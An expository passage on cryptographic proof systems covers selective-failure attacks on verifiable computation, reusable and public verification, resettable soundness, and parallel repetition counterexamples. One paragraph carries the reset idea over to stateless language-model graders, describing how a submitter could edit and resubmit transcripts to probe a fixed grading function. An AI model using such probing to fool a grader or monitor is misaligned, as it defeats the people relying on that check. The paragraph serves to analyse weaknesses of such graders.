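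Concurrent soundness guarantees only that the statements the verifier accepts are true. Yao and colleagues show that a prover may get a true statement accepted without knowing why it is true. For example, the prover can choose a statement about the verifier's public key, such as that a matching secret exists, and prove it using the verifier's messages from another session. This matters for a login, where the prover is supposed to know a secret.

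Yao and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, which requires that an algorithm can extract the prover's knowledge. The algorithm needs the verifier's secret key to play the verifier, so what it extracts might just be that key. To rule this out, they require that whatever the algorithm extracts be independent of the key, and they give protocols with a fixed number of rounds that meet this condition.

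### How a verdict leaks the client's secret

Reused secrets cause similar trouble when a client pays a server to do its computations. The client wants the value of a function F on many inputs, and the server has to prove that each answer is correct. Checking a proof must take much less work than computing F. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, published by Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno in 2010, presents a scheme that needs only two messages per input. The client prepares a secret once and uses it for every input. According to the paper, the work of preparing the secret grows with the size of the circuit that computes F, while the work of checking an answer grows only with the answer's length.

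The scheme starts from a garbled circuit. The client writes F as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random labels for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts the gates so that anyone with one label for each input wire can work out exactly one label for each output wire. A server that receives the labels for an input *x* can therefore find the label for the correct answer, but not the label for the opposite answer. If the server returns a valid label, the client knows that the answer is right.

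A garbled circuit is safe for only one input, because a server that saw the labels for two inputs could mix them. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno make it reusable with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. For each input, the client creates a new encryption key and sends the labels encrypted under it. The server evaluates the garbled circuit inside the encryption, without seeing any of the labels, and returns an encrypted output label, which the client decrypts and checks.

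The scheme is sound as long as the server doesn't find out whether the client accepted. If it does, it can extract the labels one bit at a time. Suppose F has a one-bit answer, labels are 128 bits long, and the server knows the inputs. To make the client accept the answer 0 for an input whose correct answer is 1, the server needs the label that stands for 0.

1. The client sends an input whose correct answer is 0. The server does the computation honestly and obtains an encryption of the label it wants.
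2. Before it replies, the server applies one more rule inside the encryption. If the first bit of the label is 1, the label stays as it is. If the first bit is 0, a string of zeros replaces the label. The server cannot see which of these happens.
3. The client decrypts the reply. It accepts if it finds the label and rejects if it finds the string of zeros, which is not a valid label except with negligible probability. Its verdict tells the server the first bit.
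4. In the next session with the answer 0, the server does the same with the second bit, and so on.

After 128 such sessions, the server knows the whole label. When the client next sends an input whose correct answer is 1, the server encrypts the label under that session's key, and the client accepts the wrong answer. In each of the 128 sessions, the server sent a message whose validity depended on one secret bit, and the client told it whether the message was valid, so the server learned the label without breaking the encryption or the garbled circuit.

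Gordon, Katz and colleagues (2015) call this a selective-failure attack in *Multi-Client Verifiable Computation with Stronger Security Guarantees*. They note that it completely breaks the scheme unless the client repeats the computationally intensive setup after every failure, and that it also breaks a multi-client extension of the scheme.

*Non-Interactive Delegation for Low-Space Non-Deterministic Computation* (Badrinarayanan, Khurana and colleagues, 2018) constructs a scheme in which the verifier publishes a short key once and any prover can then send proofs in a single message. The verifier checks these proofs with a secret key. A cheating prover can learn the entire secret key by sending many badly formed proofs and seeing which ones the verifier rejects. Garbled circuits do not cause this problem, which Badrinarayanan and colleagues call the verifier rejection problem. They say that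 earlier schemes of the same type also have it.

### How many verdicts are too many?

A simple calculation limits the damage that a small number of verdicts can do. Suppose that a prover that sees no verdicts can get a false answer accepted with probability at most δ over a whole series of sessions. Now let another prover see *q* verdicts and succeed with probability *d*. The first prover can imitate it by guessing all *q* verdicts in advance. The guesses are all correct with probability 2^-*q*, so the imitation succeeds with probability at least 2^-*q* · *d*. It follows that

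*d* ≤ 2^*q* · δ.

With δ = 2^-128, the bound is 2^-108 after 20 verdicts and reaches 1 after 128, where it no longer guarantees anything. The attack on the garbled circuit shows that a prover can reach this rate of leakage, since each useful verdict reveals one bit of the label and doubles the server's chance of guessing the rest.

The bound is much better if rejections are rare, because the prover then has fewer patterns of verdicts to guess from. If every verdict is an acceptance, there is only one pattern, and the prover learns nothing from the verdicts. With a million sessions and at most three rejections, there are about 2^57 patterns. A client that starts with δ = 2^-128 and stops using its key after the third rejection therefore still has a soundness error of about 2^-70, even though the server sees every verdict. In the attack on the labels, about half of the 128 verdicts would be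 rejections, so this client would stop using its key long before the server had learned the whole label.

### Replacing the key or hiding the verdict

The client can also create a new key after every rejection. Until the first rejection, the server sees only acceptances, which it could have predicted, so the original guarantee still holds for each key. But in the scheme of Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, preparing a new key takes at least as much work as computing F once. A dishonest server could force the client to do this work repeatedly by sending answers that fail verification.

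Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, reduce the work needed to create a new key. In the simplest version of their approach, the client picks a test input and computes its answer in advance. It then encrypts the test input and the real input and sends both in random order. The server cannot tell them apart, so if it gives one wrong answer, the client catches it with probability 1/2. Sending more copies lowers the chance of missing a wrong answer. But if the client reused an encrypted test, the server would recognise it and could answer it correctly while cheating on the real input. Chung and colleagues add another layer of encryption, with a new key for each session, so that the server doesn't see the tests.

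Computing the answers to the tests takes most of the work in the setup. In an improved version of the scheme, the client also has a server do this work and checks the result in a four-message exchange. If F takes *T* steps, the client's own work then grows only as a power of log *T*, which is little enough that it can repeat the setup after each rejection. The client can use one server for the setup and another to answer its questions later.

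Repeating the setup still causes a delay, so Chung and colleagues also describe a pipelined version that avoids it. In this version, both sides must keep a record of earlier sessions, and the method works only if errors are rare. It suits a client that uses one server many times and occasionally gets a wrong answer from a random fault. A server that fails on purpose can stop the process, but it cannot get a wrong answer accepted.

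*Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs* (Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein, 2011) gives a scheme in which the client needs no separate setup. The client exchanges two messages with the server for each input, and its work again grows only with a power of the logarithm of *T*. The scheme remains sound when the server learns earlier verdicts, a property called robust soundness. However, it requires a stronger assumption about what attackers can do, a new knowledge-of-exponent assumption. Assumptions of this type state that any algorithm that produces a certain pair of numbers must first have computed the exponent that connects them. The only earlier two-message scheme with robust soundness under a computational assumption covered just functions that many processors can compute very quickly in parallel.

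A client could also keep its verdicts secret, an option Chung and colleagues mention for schemes with a secret key. This requires no extra computation, but the client must behave the same way whether or not it has accepted an answer. If it withholds payment, complains, or sends the same input to a competitor where the server can notice, it reveals the verdict. Hiding verdicts is therefore practical for a client that collects results and acts on them much later, but hardly practical for one that pays for each correct answer.

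### Keys that survive their own verdicts

In some schemes, the client can keep one secret key and announce every verdict. Such a scheme has reusable soundness, which means that a prover that can submit as many proofs as it likes, and learns after each one whether the verifier accepted, still has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. A verifier can achieve this if the prover can predict its verdicts. The attack on the garbled circuit worked because the server could send a message that was equally likely to pass or fail, depending on a secret bit. If correct proofs always pass and all others fail almost regardless of the key, the prover learns nothing new from the verdicts.

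Multiplying polynomials gives a simple example. A client sends a server pairs of polynomials and asks for the product of each pair, which has degree at most 1,000. All calculations are modulo a prime *p* of about 128 bits. The client secretly picks one number *r* and uses it in every session. To check an answer, it evaluates the two polynomials at *r*, multiplies the two values, and compares the result with the value of the server's polynomial at *r*.

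A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes only if it has the same value as the correct product at *r*. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000 can have equal values at no more than 1,000 points, so *r* would have to be one of at most 1,000 numbers out of about 2^128. When the client rejects an answer, the server can rule out those numbers but learns nothing else about *r*. Even after a million wrong answers, the chance that the client has accepted any of them is at most about 2^-98. Each rejection removes only a tiny fraction of the possible values of *r*, whereas each verdict in the earlier attack halved the number of possible labels.

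General computations require more complex designs. In *Efficiently Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data*, Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro (2014) construct schemes that remain secure even if the server learns whether the client accepts its results. Their tests of an implementation indicate that the schemes are practical, but the most efficient ones handle only certain functions, such as sums with fixed weights and quadratic polynomials.

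Gordon and colleagues achieve the same protection for several clients that compute a function of their combined inputs. Their definition of security lets the attacker see the verdicts, so a scheme that meets it cannot depend on hiding them. But they have to assume that the server doesn't collude with any of the clients. They prove that without this assumption, no scheme can meet the definition for general functions, even if only one client shares what it sees with the server and otherwise follows the protocol.

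### Verification without a secret

If anyone can check a proof with public information alone, the verdict cannot reveal a secret. Parno and colleagues discovered a way to build such proofs from attribute-based encryption, and Gordon and colleagues extend it to several clients. In this encryption, a message carries an attribute, such as an input *x*, and a decryption key for a function F opens the message only if F(*x*) has the required value. For a function with a one-bit answer, a session goes as follows.

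1. The client picks two random messages. It encrypts one so that the server can read it only if F(*x*) = 0, and the other so that the server can read it only if F(*x*) = 1.
2. The client applies a function that is hard to invert to each message and publishes the two results.
3. The server decrypts the one message that it can read and returns it as its proof.
4. Anyone can apply the public function to the server's message and see which of the two published values it matches.

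The client picks new messages for each input, and checking an answer doesn't involve the client's long-term key. A server that returns a damaged message learns only that the message doesn't match, which it could have found out without the client. The basic version does not hide *x* from the server. Designers can add privacy with fully homomorphic encryption, but this makes the protocol considerably less efficient.

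When anyone can verify a proof, as with Flock, a cheating prover can check its attempts in private, so the soundness error has to be much smaller than in an interactive protocol.

Public verification also used to require stronger assumptions. When Badrinarayanan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018, single-message schemes based on standard assumptions needed a secret key for verification. Publicly verifiable ones relied on knowledge assumptions or on program obfuscation, which hides how a program works while leaving it usable. In 2021, Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin removed the need for these assumptions for all deterministic polynomial-time computations, with a publicly verifiable scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of a standard lattice problem.

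Interactive protocols can avoid the problem with less overhead if the verifier uses fresh coins in every session and keeps no secret, as in the 2026 rewinding protocol. The verifier can then announce every verdict without helping the prover in later sessions, and the bound *s* · δ still holds.

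## What if the prover can reset the verifier?

A prover that can reset the verifier can make it reuse its random coins, which can lead even a verifier with no secret key to accept a false statement. A protocol that stays sound against such a prover has resettable soundness. Micali and Reyzin defined this property for verifiers with registered keys, as the strongest of their four notions of soundness. *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) studies it without keys or any other setup.

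### A verifier with fixed coins is a function

Once the verifier has fixed its random coins *r*, it has exactly one reply for each combination of a statement and a list of messages from the prover. Cryptographers call the rule that determines this reply the next-message function.

1. The verifier picks *r* at random, once.
2. The prover sends any history it likes, meaning a statement and a list of messages it might have sent so far. The verifier returns its next message for that history. The prover can then change one of the messages and see how the reply changes.
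3. The prover succeeds if it finds a complete conversation about a false statement that the verifier accepts with the coins *r*.

A protocol has resettable soundness if no prover can succeed with more than negligible probability after a polynomial number of queries. In the full definition, the prover can also switch between several copies of the verifier, each with its own fixed coins.

Goyal and Sahai explain in *Resettably Secure Computation* that resets also let an attacker interleave sessions. The attacker breaks off session A halfway, resets the other party and runs session B. It then resets the party again and repeats its old messages from session A. Because the party uses the same coins, it gives the same replies, so session A resumes where it stopped, and the attacker now knows what happened in session B.

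Smart cards are the standard example of a device that an attacker can reset. They draw their power from the reader, so cutting the power returns the card to its starting state, and many cannot produce new random bits while they run. Bitansky and Paneth give virtual machines as another example in *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*. The operator of a virtual machine can usually save a snapshot and restore it later. If the snapshot includes the random bits for a session, the restored machine reuses them.

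A stateless server is exposed to reset attacks even if nobody can physically reset it. A server that remembers every open conversation can run out of memory when an attacker opens thousands and finishes none. To avoid this, the server can keep no record and have the client send the whole conversation each time. But because the server applies the same fixed function to whatever arrives, the client can in effect reset it by sending an older or edited conversation. Goyal and Maji's *Stateless Cryptographic Protocols* reduces the problem of designing protocols for stateless parties to that of designing protocols that withstand resets.

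A language model that grades transcripts can have the same form. If it keeps no memory between calls, runs with a fixed random seed and grades whatever transcript it receives, its grade is a fixed function of the transcript. Whoever submits the transcript can change one line and submit it again. This is an inference from the definition, since the cryptographic papers do not discuss such graders. The inference covers the attack but not the repairs, because they start from a protocol with a known soundness error for one session, and a language model has no such known error.

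### Forty challenges and at most forty resets

Suppose the verifier runs 40 rounds of the graph isomorphism test one after another and stops at the first wrong answer. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a cheating prover passes one ordinary session with probability 2^-40.

Suppose the verifier's 40 challenge bits are fixed and the prover can reset the verifier. In each round, the prover guesses the bit and sends a renamed copy of the matching graph. If the guess is wrong, the prover resets the verifier and sends a renamed copy of the other graph. The verifier asks about that graph again because its challenge bit hasn't changed.

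The prover resets the verifier once for each wrong guess, so it needs 20 resets on average and never more than 40. If every reset returns the verifier to the beginning, the prover has to replay the earlier rounds, but it still plays at most 860 rounds in total. The verifier always accepts the false statement at the end.

### Challenges that depend on the conversation

Barak and colleagues fix this with a pseudorandom function. The verifier stores only a secret seed and computes each challenge by applying the function to all the messages the prover has sent so far. If the prover repeats its messages after a reset, it gets the same challenge, but changing any of them produces a challenge that looks freshly random. The prover therefore can't learn a challenge first and then adapt its message to it.

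A prover that can reset the verifier can keep trying new messages until it gets a challenge that suits it. In a round with a one-bit challenge, the prover sends a copy of G0 and needs the challenge 0. If it gets 1, it goes back one step and tries a different copy of G0. Getting a 0 takes two tries on average. The prover then keeps that message and moves on to the next round, so forty rounds take about 80 tries.

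If the verifier instead receives 40 copies at once and replies with one 40-bit challenge, the prover has to match all 40 bits in the same try, which takes about 2^40 tries. The table shows the cases in between, assuming graphs with enough different renamings. Every row has a soundness error of 2^-40 in an ordinary session.

| Challenges in sequence | Bits in each challenge | Average number of tries |
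|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 10 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 5 | 256 |
| 40 | 1 | 80 |

How well the transformed protocol resists resets therefore depends on both the soundness error of one session and how the protocol spreads that error over its rounds.

### Why the theorem covers only a fixed number of rounds

The transformation works for public-coin protocols with a fixed number of rounds and a negligible soundness error. In *Post-quantum Resettably-Sound Zero Knowledge*, Bitansky, Kellner and Shmueli (2021) say both restrictions come from the security proof, which resembles the proof for many ordinary sessions.

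Let P* be a resetting prover that makes at most *q* queries and succeeds with probability *d* against a protocol with *k* challenges. A second prover, B, talks to the real verifier in one ordinary session and runs P* internally. For each of the *k* challenges, B guesses which of P*'s queries will belong to the conversation that the verifier finally accepts. It passes those queries to the real verifier and answers the others with coins of its own. All *k* guesses are right with probability 1/*q*^*k*. If δ is the soundness error of one session, then

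*d* ≤ *q*^*k* · δ,

apart from the negligible chance that P* can distinguish the pseudorandom challenges from random ones.

With δ = 2^-40 and a million queries (about 2^20), the bound is 2^-20 for one challenge but reaches 1 for two. If *k* is constant, *q*^*k* is polynomial, so the product is negligible when δ is. If *k* grows with the length of the statement, the bound may guarantee nothing.

Suppose the verifier runs ten copies of the graph test in parallel and repeats this ten times in sequence. The error in one session is 2^-100, but a resetting prover needs only about 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 tries to cheat. Bitansky and colleagues use a protocol built this way to show that the theorem itself fails as soon as the number of rounds grows, however slowly.

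Some protocols with many rounds are still safe. In *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner study state restoration, a related attack on public-coin protocols in which the prover returns the verifier to an earlier state and the verifier continues with fresh coins. The numbers of tries in the table also apply to this attack. A protocol's resistance to it determines, up to small factors, how secure the protocol remains when a hash function supplies the challenges, as in Flock.

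Holmgren (2019) proves in *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks* that withstanding state restoration is equivalent to round-by-round soundness. Roughly, round-by-round soundness means that a conversation about a false statement starts out doomed and each challenge has only a tiny probability of rescuing it. If that probability is 2^-100 in every round, a prover who makes *q* tries succeeds with probability at most *q* · 2^-100, however many rounds there are. In the test with 40 one-bit challenges, the last challenge alone can rescue a conversation with probability 1/2.

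The transformation is restricted to public coins for a different reason. P* may follow the real conversation up to some point and then send a different message. B must then continue the verifier's side of this new branch, which may require coins that the real verifier is still hiding. A public-coin verifier has no hidden coins, so this problem doesn't arise. In a three-message protocol, the verifier sends only one message, so B has nothing to continue, and the transformation works even with hidden coins.

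A longer protocol with hidden coins can fail completely, as the following version of the graph test shows.

1. The verifier commits to 40 challenge bits.
2. The prover sends 40 renamed graphs.
3. The verifier opens the commitment.
4. The prover answers all 40 challenges.

In one ordinary session, the soundness error is still about 2^-40. But a resetting prover can play until step 3, read the bits, reset the verifier to the end of step 1, and send 40 graphs that fit those bits. One reset is enough, and the pseudorandom function doesn't prevent this attack because the commitment has already fixed the bits.

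### The conflict with zero knowledge

Designers have the verifier commit to its challenge first to achieve zero knowledge. With 40 parallel copies and no commitment, a simulator might need about 2^40 attempts to guess a dishonest verifier's challenge. With the commitment, the simulator can read the challenge bits, rewind the verifier and prepare matching graphs. A prover that can reset the verifier uses the same method to prove a false statement.

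The problem affects every protocol with a black-box simulator. A resetting prover can do everything such a simulator does, so it can run the simulator against the real verifier. On true statements, the simulator nearly always produces an accepted conversation, because an honest prover would and the simulator's output has to look like a real conversation. On false statements, there are two possibilities.

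- The simulator sometimes produces an accepted conversation here too. The resetting prover then gets a false statement accepted.
- The simulator almost never does. Then anyone can find out whether a statement is true by running the simulator with their own copy of the verifier and checking whether it accepts. The statement was easy to decide, and the verifier didn't need a prover.

Black-box zero knowledge and resettable soundness are therefore compatible only for statements that an efficient randomised algorithm can decide.

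Proofs allow the prover unlimited computing power. Barak and colleagues show that resettably sound zero-knowledge proofs exist only for languages in P/poly, whatever kind of simulator is used. A language is a set of true statements, and it belongs to P/poly if, for every length, some circuit of polynomial size can separate the true statements of that length from the false ones.

After seeing enough replies, a prover with unlimited computing power can try every possible seed of the pseudorandom function until it finds one consistent with them, and then compute the remaining challenges in advance. The transformation therefore produces an argument, even if the original protocol was a proof.

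Resettably sound proofs are possible for a much larger set of statements if they don't have to be zero knowledge. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor constructed two-message proofs called ZAPs, in which the verifier sends random bits and the prover replies. The prover sees all the verifier's random bits before it replies, so resetting the verifier gives the prover no further advantage. ZAPs provide witness indistinguishability, a weaker protection than zero knowledge. If a statement is true for several reasons, the verifier can't tell which one the prover used, but it may learn other things.

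### Simulators that read the verifier's program

Arguments can avoid the conflict if the simulator uses the verifier's program, which a resetting prover lacks. For example, a prover with a smart card in its reader sees only the card's replies. In 2001, Boaz Barak designed the first zero-knowledge argument that relies on this difference.

1. The prover sends a commitment *c* to a program.
2. The verifier sends a long random string *u*.
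3. The prover shows that either its statement is true or the committed program outputs *u* when it receives *c* as input. It does not reveal which.

An honest prover commits to something meaningless and uses the truth of its statement in step 3. The simulator commits to the verifier's own program, which outputs *u* in reply to *c* by definition. A cheating prover has to commit before it sees *u*. If it resets the verifier and commits to a program that outputs this *u*, the commitment changes, so the pseudorandom function produces a new string.

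The verifier's program may be longer than any limit set in advance, so the prover commits to a short hash of it, and step 3 uses an argument that stays short even when the program is long. Because the verifier sends only random messages and the number of rounds is constant, Barak and colleagues could apply their transformation to obtain resettably sound zero-knowledge arguments for every statement in NP, meaning every statement with a short proof that is easy to check. They assume only that there are collision-resistant hash functions, which are functions for which no efficient attacker can find two inputs with the same output.

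They also used these arguments to improve protocols with registered keys. Earlier constructions relied on complexity leveraging, which requires stronger hardness assumptions. Now collision resistance against polynomial-time attackers is enough for zero-knowledge arguments with a fixed number of rounds, even when the verifier can reset the prover.

Resettable soundness depends on the prover not having the verifier's program and seed. This may be realistic for a tamper-resistant smart card. But the operator of a virtual machine can often read its memory as well as restore it, so a prover who operates the verifier's machine may be able to read the seed.

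For a decade, every such construction used Barak's technique. In 2012, Bitansky and Paneth found another way to exploit the difference between having a program and only seeing its outputs. They used unobfuscatable functions, which contain a secret key *k*. Nobody can efficiently learn *k* by querying the function, but anyone who has a program that computes it can extract *k*, however well disguised the code is.

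A simplified example shows how this is possible. Let the function return a secret string β when it receives a secret string α. Let it also accept programs as input, run them on α, and reveal *k* if the result is β. Someone who has a program for the function can learn *k* by submitting that program as the input, while someone who can only query the function would have to guess α or β. The actual construction is more complicated, partly because a program is generally too long to be its own input.

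In the protocol of Bitansky and Paneth, the verifier picks such a function and commits to its key, *k*. The prover may learn the function's value at one point of its choice. The prover then proves that either its statement is true or it knows *k*, again without revealing which. A cheating prover can learn more values of the function by resetting the verifier, but these don't reveal *k*. The simulator turns the verifier's program into a program for the function and extracts *k* from that program.

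This construction relies on oblivious transfer but does not require collision-resistant hash functions. In oblivious transfer, a receiver gets one of two items from a sender without revealing which one it chose or learning anything about the other.

Bitansky and Paneth also prove a converse, that any resettably sound zero-knowledge argument of knowledge can be used to build a function that no one can hide inside a program. The function behaves like the verifier and outputs a secret bit when given an accepted conversation. Someone who can only query the function would have to cheat a resettable verifier to get the bit, but someone with its program can run the zero-knowledge simulator to get an accepted conversation, and so the bit.

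*Non-Black-Box Simulation from One-Way Functions And Applications to Resettable Security* (Chung, Pass and Seth, 2013) reduced the assumption further, giving a constant-round argument that needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This assumption is essentially the weakest possible, since Rafail Ostrovsky and Avi Wigderson had shown that zero-knowledge arguments for statements that are hard to decide on average already imply one-way functions.

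### When each side can reset the other

The prover and the verifier sometimes both need protection from resets. If both run on virtual machines, for example, an attacker on either side may be able to restore the other to an earlier state. Barak and colleagues conjectured in 2001 that an argument could be resettably sound and also remain zero-knowledge when the verifier resets the prover. At the time, they had only ZAPs, which give the prover weaker protection.

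*Resolving the Simultaneous Resettability Conjecture and a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Strategy* (Deng, Goyal and Sahai, 2009) gave the first such protocol. A verifier that can reset the prover can nest sessions inside one another, and simulators usually handle nesting by rewinding layer after layer. The simulator must also use the verifier's program, because resettable soundness conflicts with black-box simulation. Combining the two methods had previously made the simulator's work grow exponentially, which the new strategy avoids.

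This protocol still used ZAPs, which require stronger assumptions than one-way functions. In *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues replaced them with a construction based on an impossibility result. Joe Kilian, Erez Petrank and Charles Rackoff had shown that, except for trivial statements, four-message protocols can't stay zero-knowledge in many nested sessions if the simulator is black-box. Their argument implies that when a verifier runs enough copies of a four-message protocol in a certain nested order and derives its coins from the conversation, at least one copy stays sound however often the prover rewinds the verifier.

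A designer can therefore build this nested schedule into a single protocol in which the verifier accepts only if every copy succeeds. A resetting prover would have to cheat in all of them, including the one that remains sound. The nesting also preserves witness indistinguishability. No suitable four-message protocol based only on one-way functions was available, so the final construction uses a more elaborate schedule in which the verifier randomly ends some copies early and accepts them. With these building blocks in place of ZAPs, one-way functions are enough to protect both the prover and the verifier.

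The number of rounds in this protocol still grows with the security level. Chongchitmate, Ostrovsky and Visconti (2017) made it constant in *Resettably-Sound Resettable Zero Knowledge in Constant Rounds*, but they needed much stronger assumptions. These include indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was the original.

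Other joint computations are harder to protect, because resets let a party repeat the computation with new inputs. Goyal and Sahai mention the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. Someone who can reset the other party can repeat the comparison with different amounts, and 30 comparisons are enough to determine any fortune below a billion dollars to the nearest dollar. No protocol can prevent this, since every answer is correct and permitted. Goyal and Sahai can guarantee only that the attacker learns nothing beyond the results of these repeated runs. Goyal and Maji extend this kind of guarantee, for most functions, to protocols in which the attacker can reset any honest party.

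### Provers with quantum computers

A quantum prover might be able to send the verifier a superposition, a single query that combines many histories. Bitansky and colleagues define resettable soundness against such provers. Superposition queries make short challenges less secure because Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, can use them to find a message with a suitable 40-bit challenge after about 2^20 queries instead of 2^40. A designer needs an 80-bit challenge to make this attack require about 2^40 queries again.

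The transformation with the pseudorandom function still works for three-message protocols and for public-coin protocols with a fixed number of rounds, provided that the function resists quantum queries. But observing a quantum query changes it, so B can no longer write down P*'s queries and choose one to pass on. Instead, B picks one query at random, measures it, sends the result to the real verifier, and makes all later replies consistent with the verifier's answer. A message that is important to P*'s attack must carry enough weight in some query for B to have a reasonable chance of finding it.

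The conflict with black-box zero knowledge also remains, except for statements that a quantum computer can decide efficiently. Barak's solution doesn't carry over directly because nobody had found a public-coin zero-knowledge argument with a fixed number of rounds that is secure against quantum attackers. Bitansky and colleagues therefore modify a different protocol, whose simulator runs the verifier's program under encryption. They assume that certain systems of noisy linear equations are hard even for quantum computers to solve, and that fully homomorphic encryption is possible for quantum computations.

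A prover can make superposition queries only if the verifier's device can process them. An ordinary smart card answers one definite message history at a time, so even a quantum prover needs about 2^40 tries to get a suitable 40-bit challenge from it.

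## Does running many copies in parallel lower the error?

To be more certain of a claim, a verifier can run *k* copies of the same test in parallel and accept only if the prover passes all of them. If the results were independent, a soundness error of δ would fall to δ^*k*. The verifier makes its random choices independently in each copy, but the prover's answers may not be independent, because the prover can use what it sees in one copy to answer in another.

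When the copies run sequentially, each session starts with fresh coins after the earlier ones have ended. Whatever happened before, a cheating prover passes the next session with probability at most δ, so it passes all *k* with probability at most δ^*k*.

The proof for arguments takes one more step, because δ bounds the success probability of efficient provers only. Suppose an efficient prover passes ten sequential sessions with probability above δ^10. Then in at least one session, say the seventh, its chance of passing given that it passed all the earlier ones is above δ. A single-session prover can exploit this by simulating the first six verifiers itself, starting again whenever one of them rejects, and then running the seventh session with the real verifier. This is efficient only if six passes in a row happen reasonably often, so the bound for arguments is δ^*k* plus a negligible term.

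Running forty copies of the graph isomorphism test one after another takes 120 messages, while running them in parallel takes three. For proofs with a single prover, *k* parallel copies also reduce the error from δ to δ^*k*. In *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* (1997), Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor remark that people seem to have assumed the same for arguments, and show that it is not true in general.

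### Two copies that pass or fail together

Their counterexample uses public-key encryption. The prover claims to hold the secret key, which a cheating prover doesn't have. The encryption must be non-malleable, meaning nobody can turn an encrypted bit into a different ciphertext with related contents. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2007) gives a slightly modified version, in which one copy goes as follows.

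1. The verifier picks a random bit *b*, encrypts it with fresh randomness *r*, and sends the ciphertext B.
2. The prover sends a ciphertext C that contains a bit of its own.
3. The verifier reveals *b* and *r*.
4. The prover reveals the bit and the randomness it used for C. The verifier repeats the encryption to check them, and accepts if the bit equals *b* and C differs from B.

An honest prover decrypts B to get the bit *b*, then encrypts *b* again with new randomness and sends the result as C. A cheating prover has to send C before it learns *b*. It can't send B back, because the verifier rejects an exact copy, and non-malleability prevents it from turning B into a different encryption of *b*. C can therefore contain only a guess, so the soundness error of a single run of the protocol is 1/2, up to a negligible term.

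Now the verifier runs two copies in parallel, which we can treat as two verifiers that follow the same program independently.

1. Verifier 1 sends B1, and verifier 2 sends B2.
2. The prover sends B2 to verifier 1 and B1 to verifier 2.
3. Verifier 1 reveals *b*1 and its randomness, and verifier 2 reveals *b*2 and its randomness.
4. The prover gives each verifier what the other has just revealed.

Each verifier receives a correct opening of a ciphertext that differs from its own. Both accept if *b*1 equals *b*2, so the prover passes both copies with probability 1/2. Independent guesses would pass both with probability 1/4.

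The attack makes the passes coincide without increasing their average number, which is still one across the two copies, as the bound *s* · δ requires. If a single false acceptance is enough to cause harm, this prover is less dangerous than one that guesses independently, because it gets at least one acceptance with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4. But it gets both copies to accept with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, so requiring the second copy to accept as well doesn't lower the error.

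The attack fails when the copies run sequentially, because the first copy ends before B2 exists. A verifier could also block this particular attack by comparing ciphertexts across copies, but a general theorem about parallel repetition has to cover copies that run independently.

### A protocol that no number of copies can fix

The example extends to any fixed number of copies *k*. The prover sends *k* − 1 ciphertexts in step 2, and the verifier accepts if the exclusive or of their bits equals *b*. A cheating prover that faces *k* copies sends each verifier the other verifiers' ciphertexts. The verifiers then all accept if the exclusive or of all *k* bits is 0, and all reject otherwise. The prover therefore passes all *k* copies with probability 1/2, however large *k* is.

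However, the designer has to choose *k* in advance, and the verifier can run more copies than that. If it runs ten copies of the protocol built for two, a prover that pairs them up passes with probability 1/32, which is far above 1/1024 but well below 1/2. The messages also get longer as *k* grows. Pietrzak and Wikström note that this left open whether enough copies would always reduce the error when message length is fixed.

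They answered this with a single protocol in which the prover chooses *k* during the session. To keep the verifier's work small, the prover sends short hashes instead of long lists and uses universal arguments to show that the hashed lists are correct. In a universal argument, the verifier's work depends on the length of the statement and hardly at all on the length of the computation it describes.

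1. The verifier picks a random number *b* from 0 to 16 and sends an encryption of it, B.
2. The prover sends *k* and a hash of a list of *k* − 1 ciphertexts. It shows that it knows such a list and that B is not in it.
3. The verifier reveals *b* and its randomness.
4. The prover sends a hash of the openings of its ciphertexts. It shows that they are correct and that their numbers and *b* add up to a multiple of 17.

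An honest prover uses a list with just one ciphertext. A cheating prover facing *k* copies again uses the ciphertexts from the other copies. All the verifiers accept if the *k* random numbers add up to a multiple of 17, which happens with probability 1/17.

The protocol, including its universal arguments, takes eight rounds, counting each message as a round. One copy has a soundness error of 3/4, and no polynomial number of parallel copies reduces it below 1/17. Parallel repetition may therefore help a little, but it cannot make the error negligible. Ten sequential copies reduce the error to 5.6%, just below 1/17. The result assumes collision-resistant hash functions and an encryption scheme that withstands attackers with somewhat more than polynomial running time, because the prover may choose a *k* larger than any fixed polynomial.

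Pietrzak and Wikström also describe a four-round protocol whose error stays at 1/2 for any polynomial number of parallel copies. It uses an idealised group in which inverting a random element is hard, and they knew of no real group that could replace it.

### Parallel copies of a verifier with a secret

The counterexamples so far use verifiers without secrets. If the verifier has a secret key, parallel repetition can even increase the error. Pietrzak and Wikström give a protocol in which the verifier and the honest prover both know the secret key of an encryption scheme.

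1. The verifier encrypts a random bit and sends the ciphertext B.
2. The prover sends a ciphertext C.
3. If C differs from B, the verifier decrypts C and sends back the result.
4. The prover names the bit in B, and the verifier accepts if it is right.

A verifier will decrypt any ciphertext a cheating prover sends except its own challenge, which is the one the prover needs. If the encryption scheme remains secure under such requests, the prover's chance of passing one session is 1/2, and *k* sequential sessions reduce this to (1/2)^*k*. In parallel, the prover can send each verifier the next verifier's ciphertext, and send the last verifier the first one's. Each verifier then decrypts another's challenge, and the prover almost certainly passes every copy. Even two copies raise the error from 1/2 to nearly 1. The bound *s* · δ doesn't rule this out, because a prover without the key cannot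 imitate the other verifiers.

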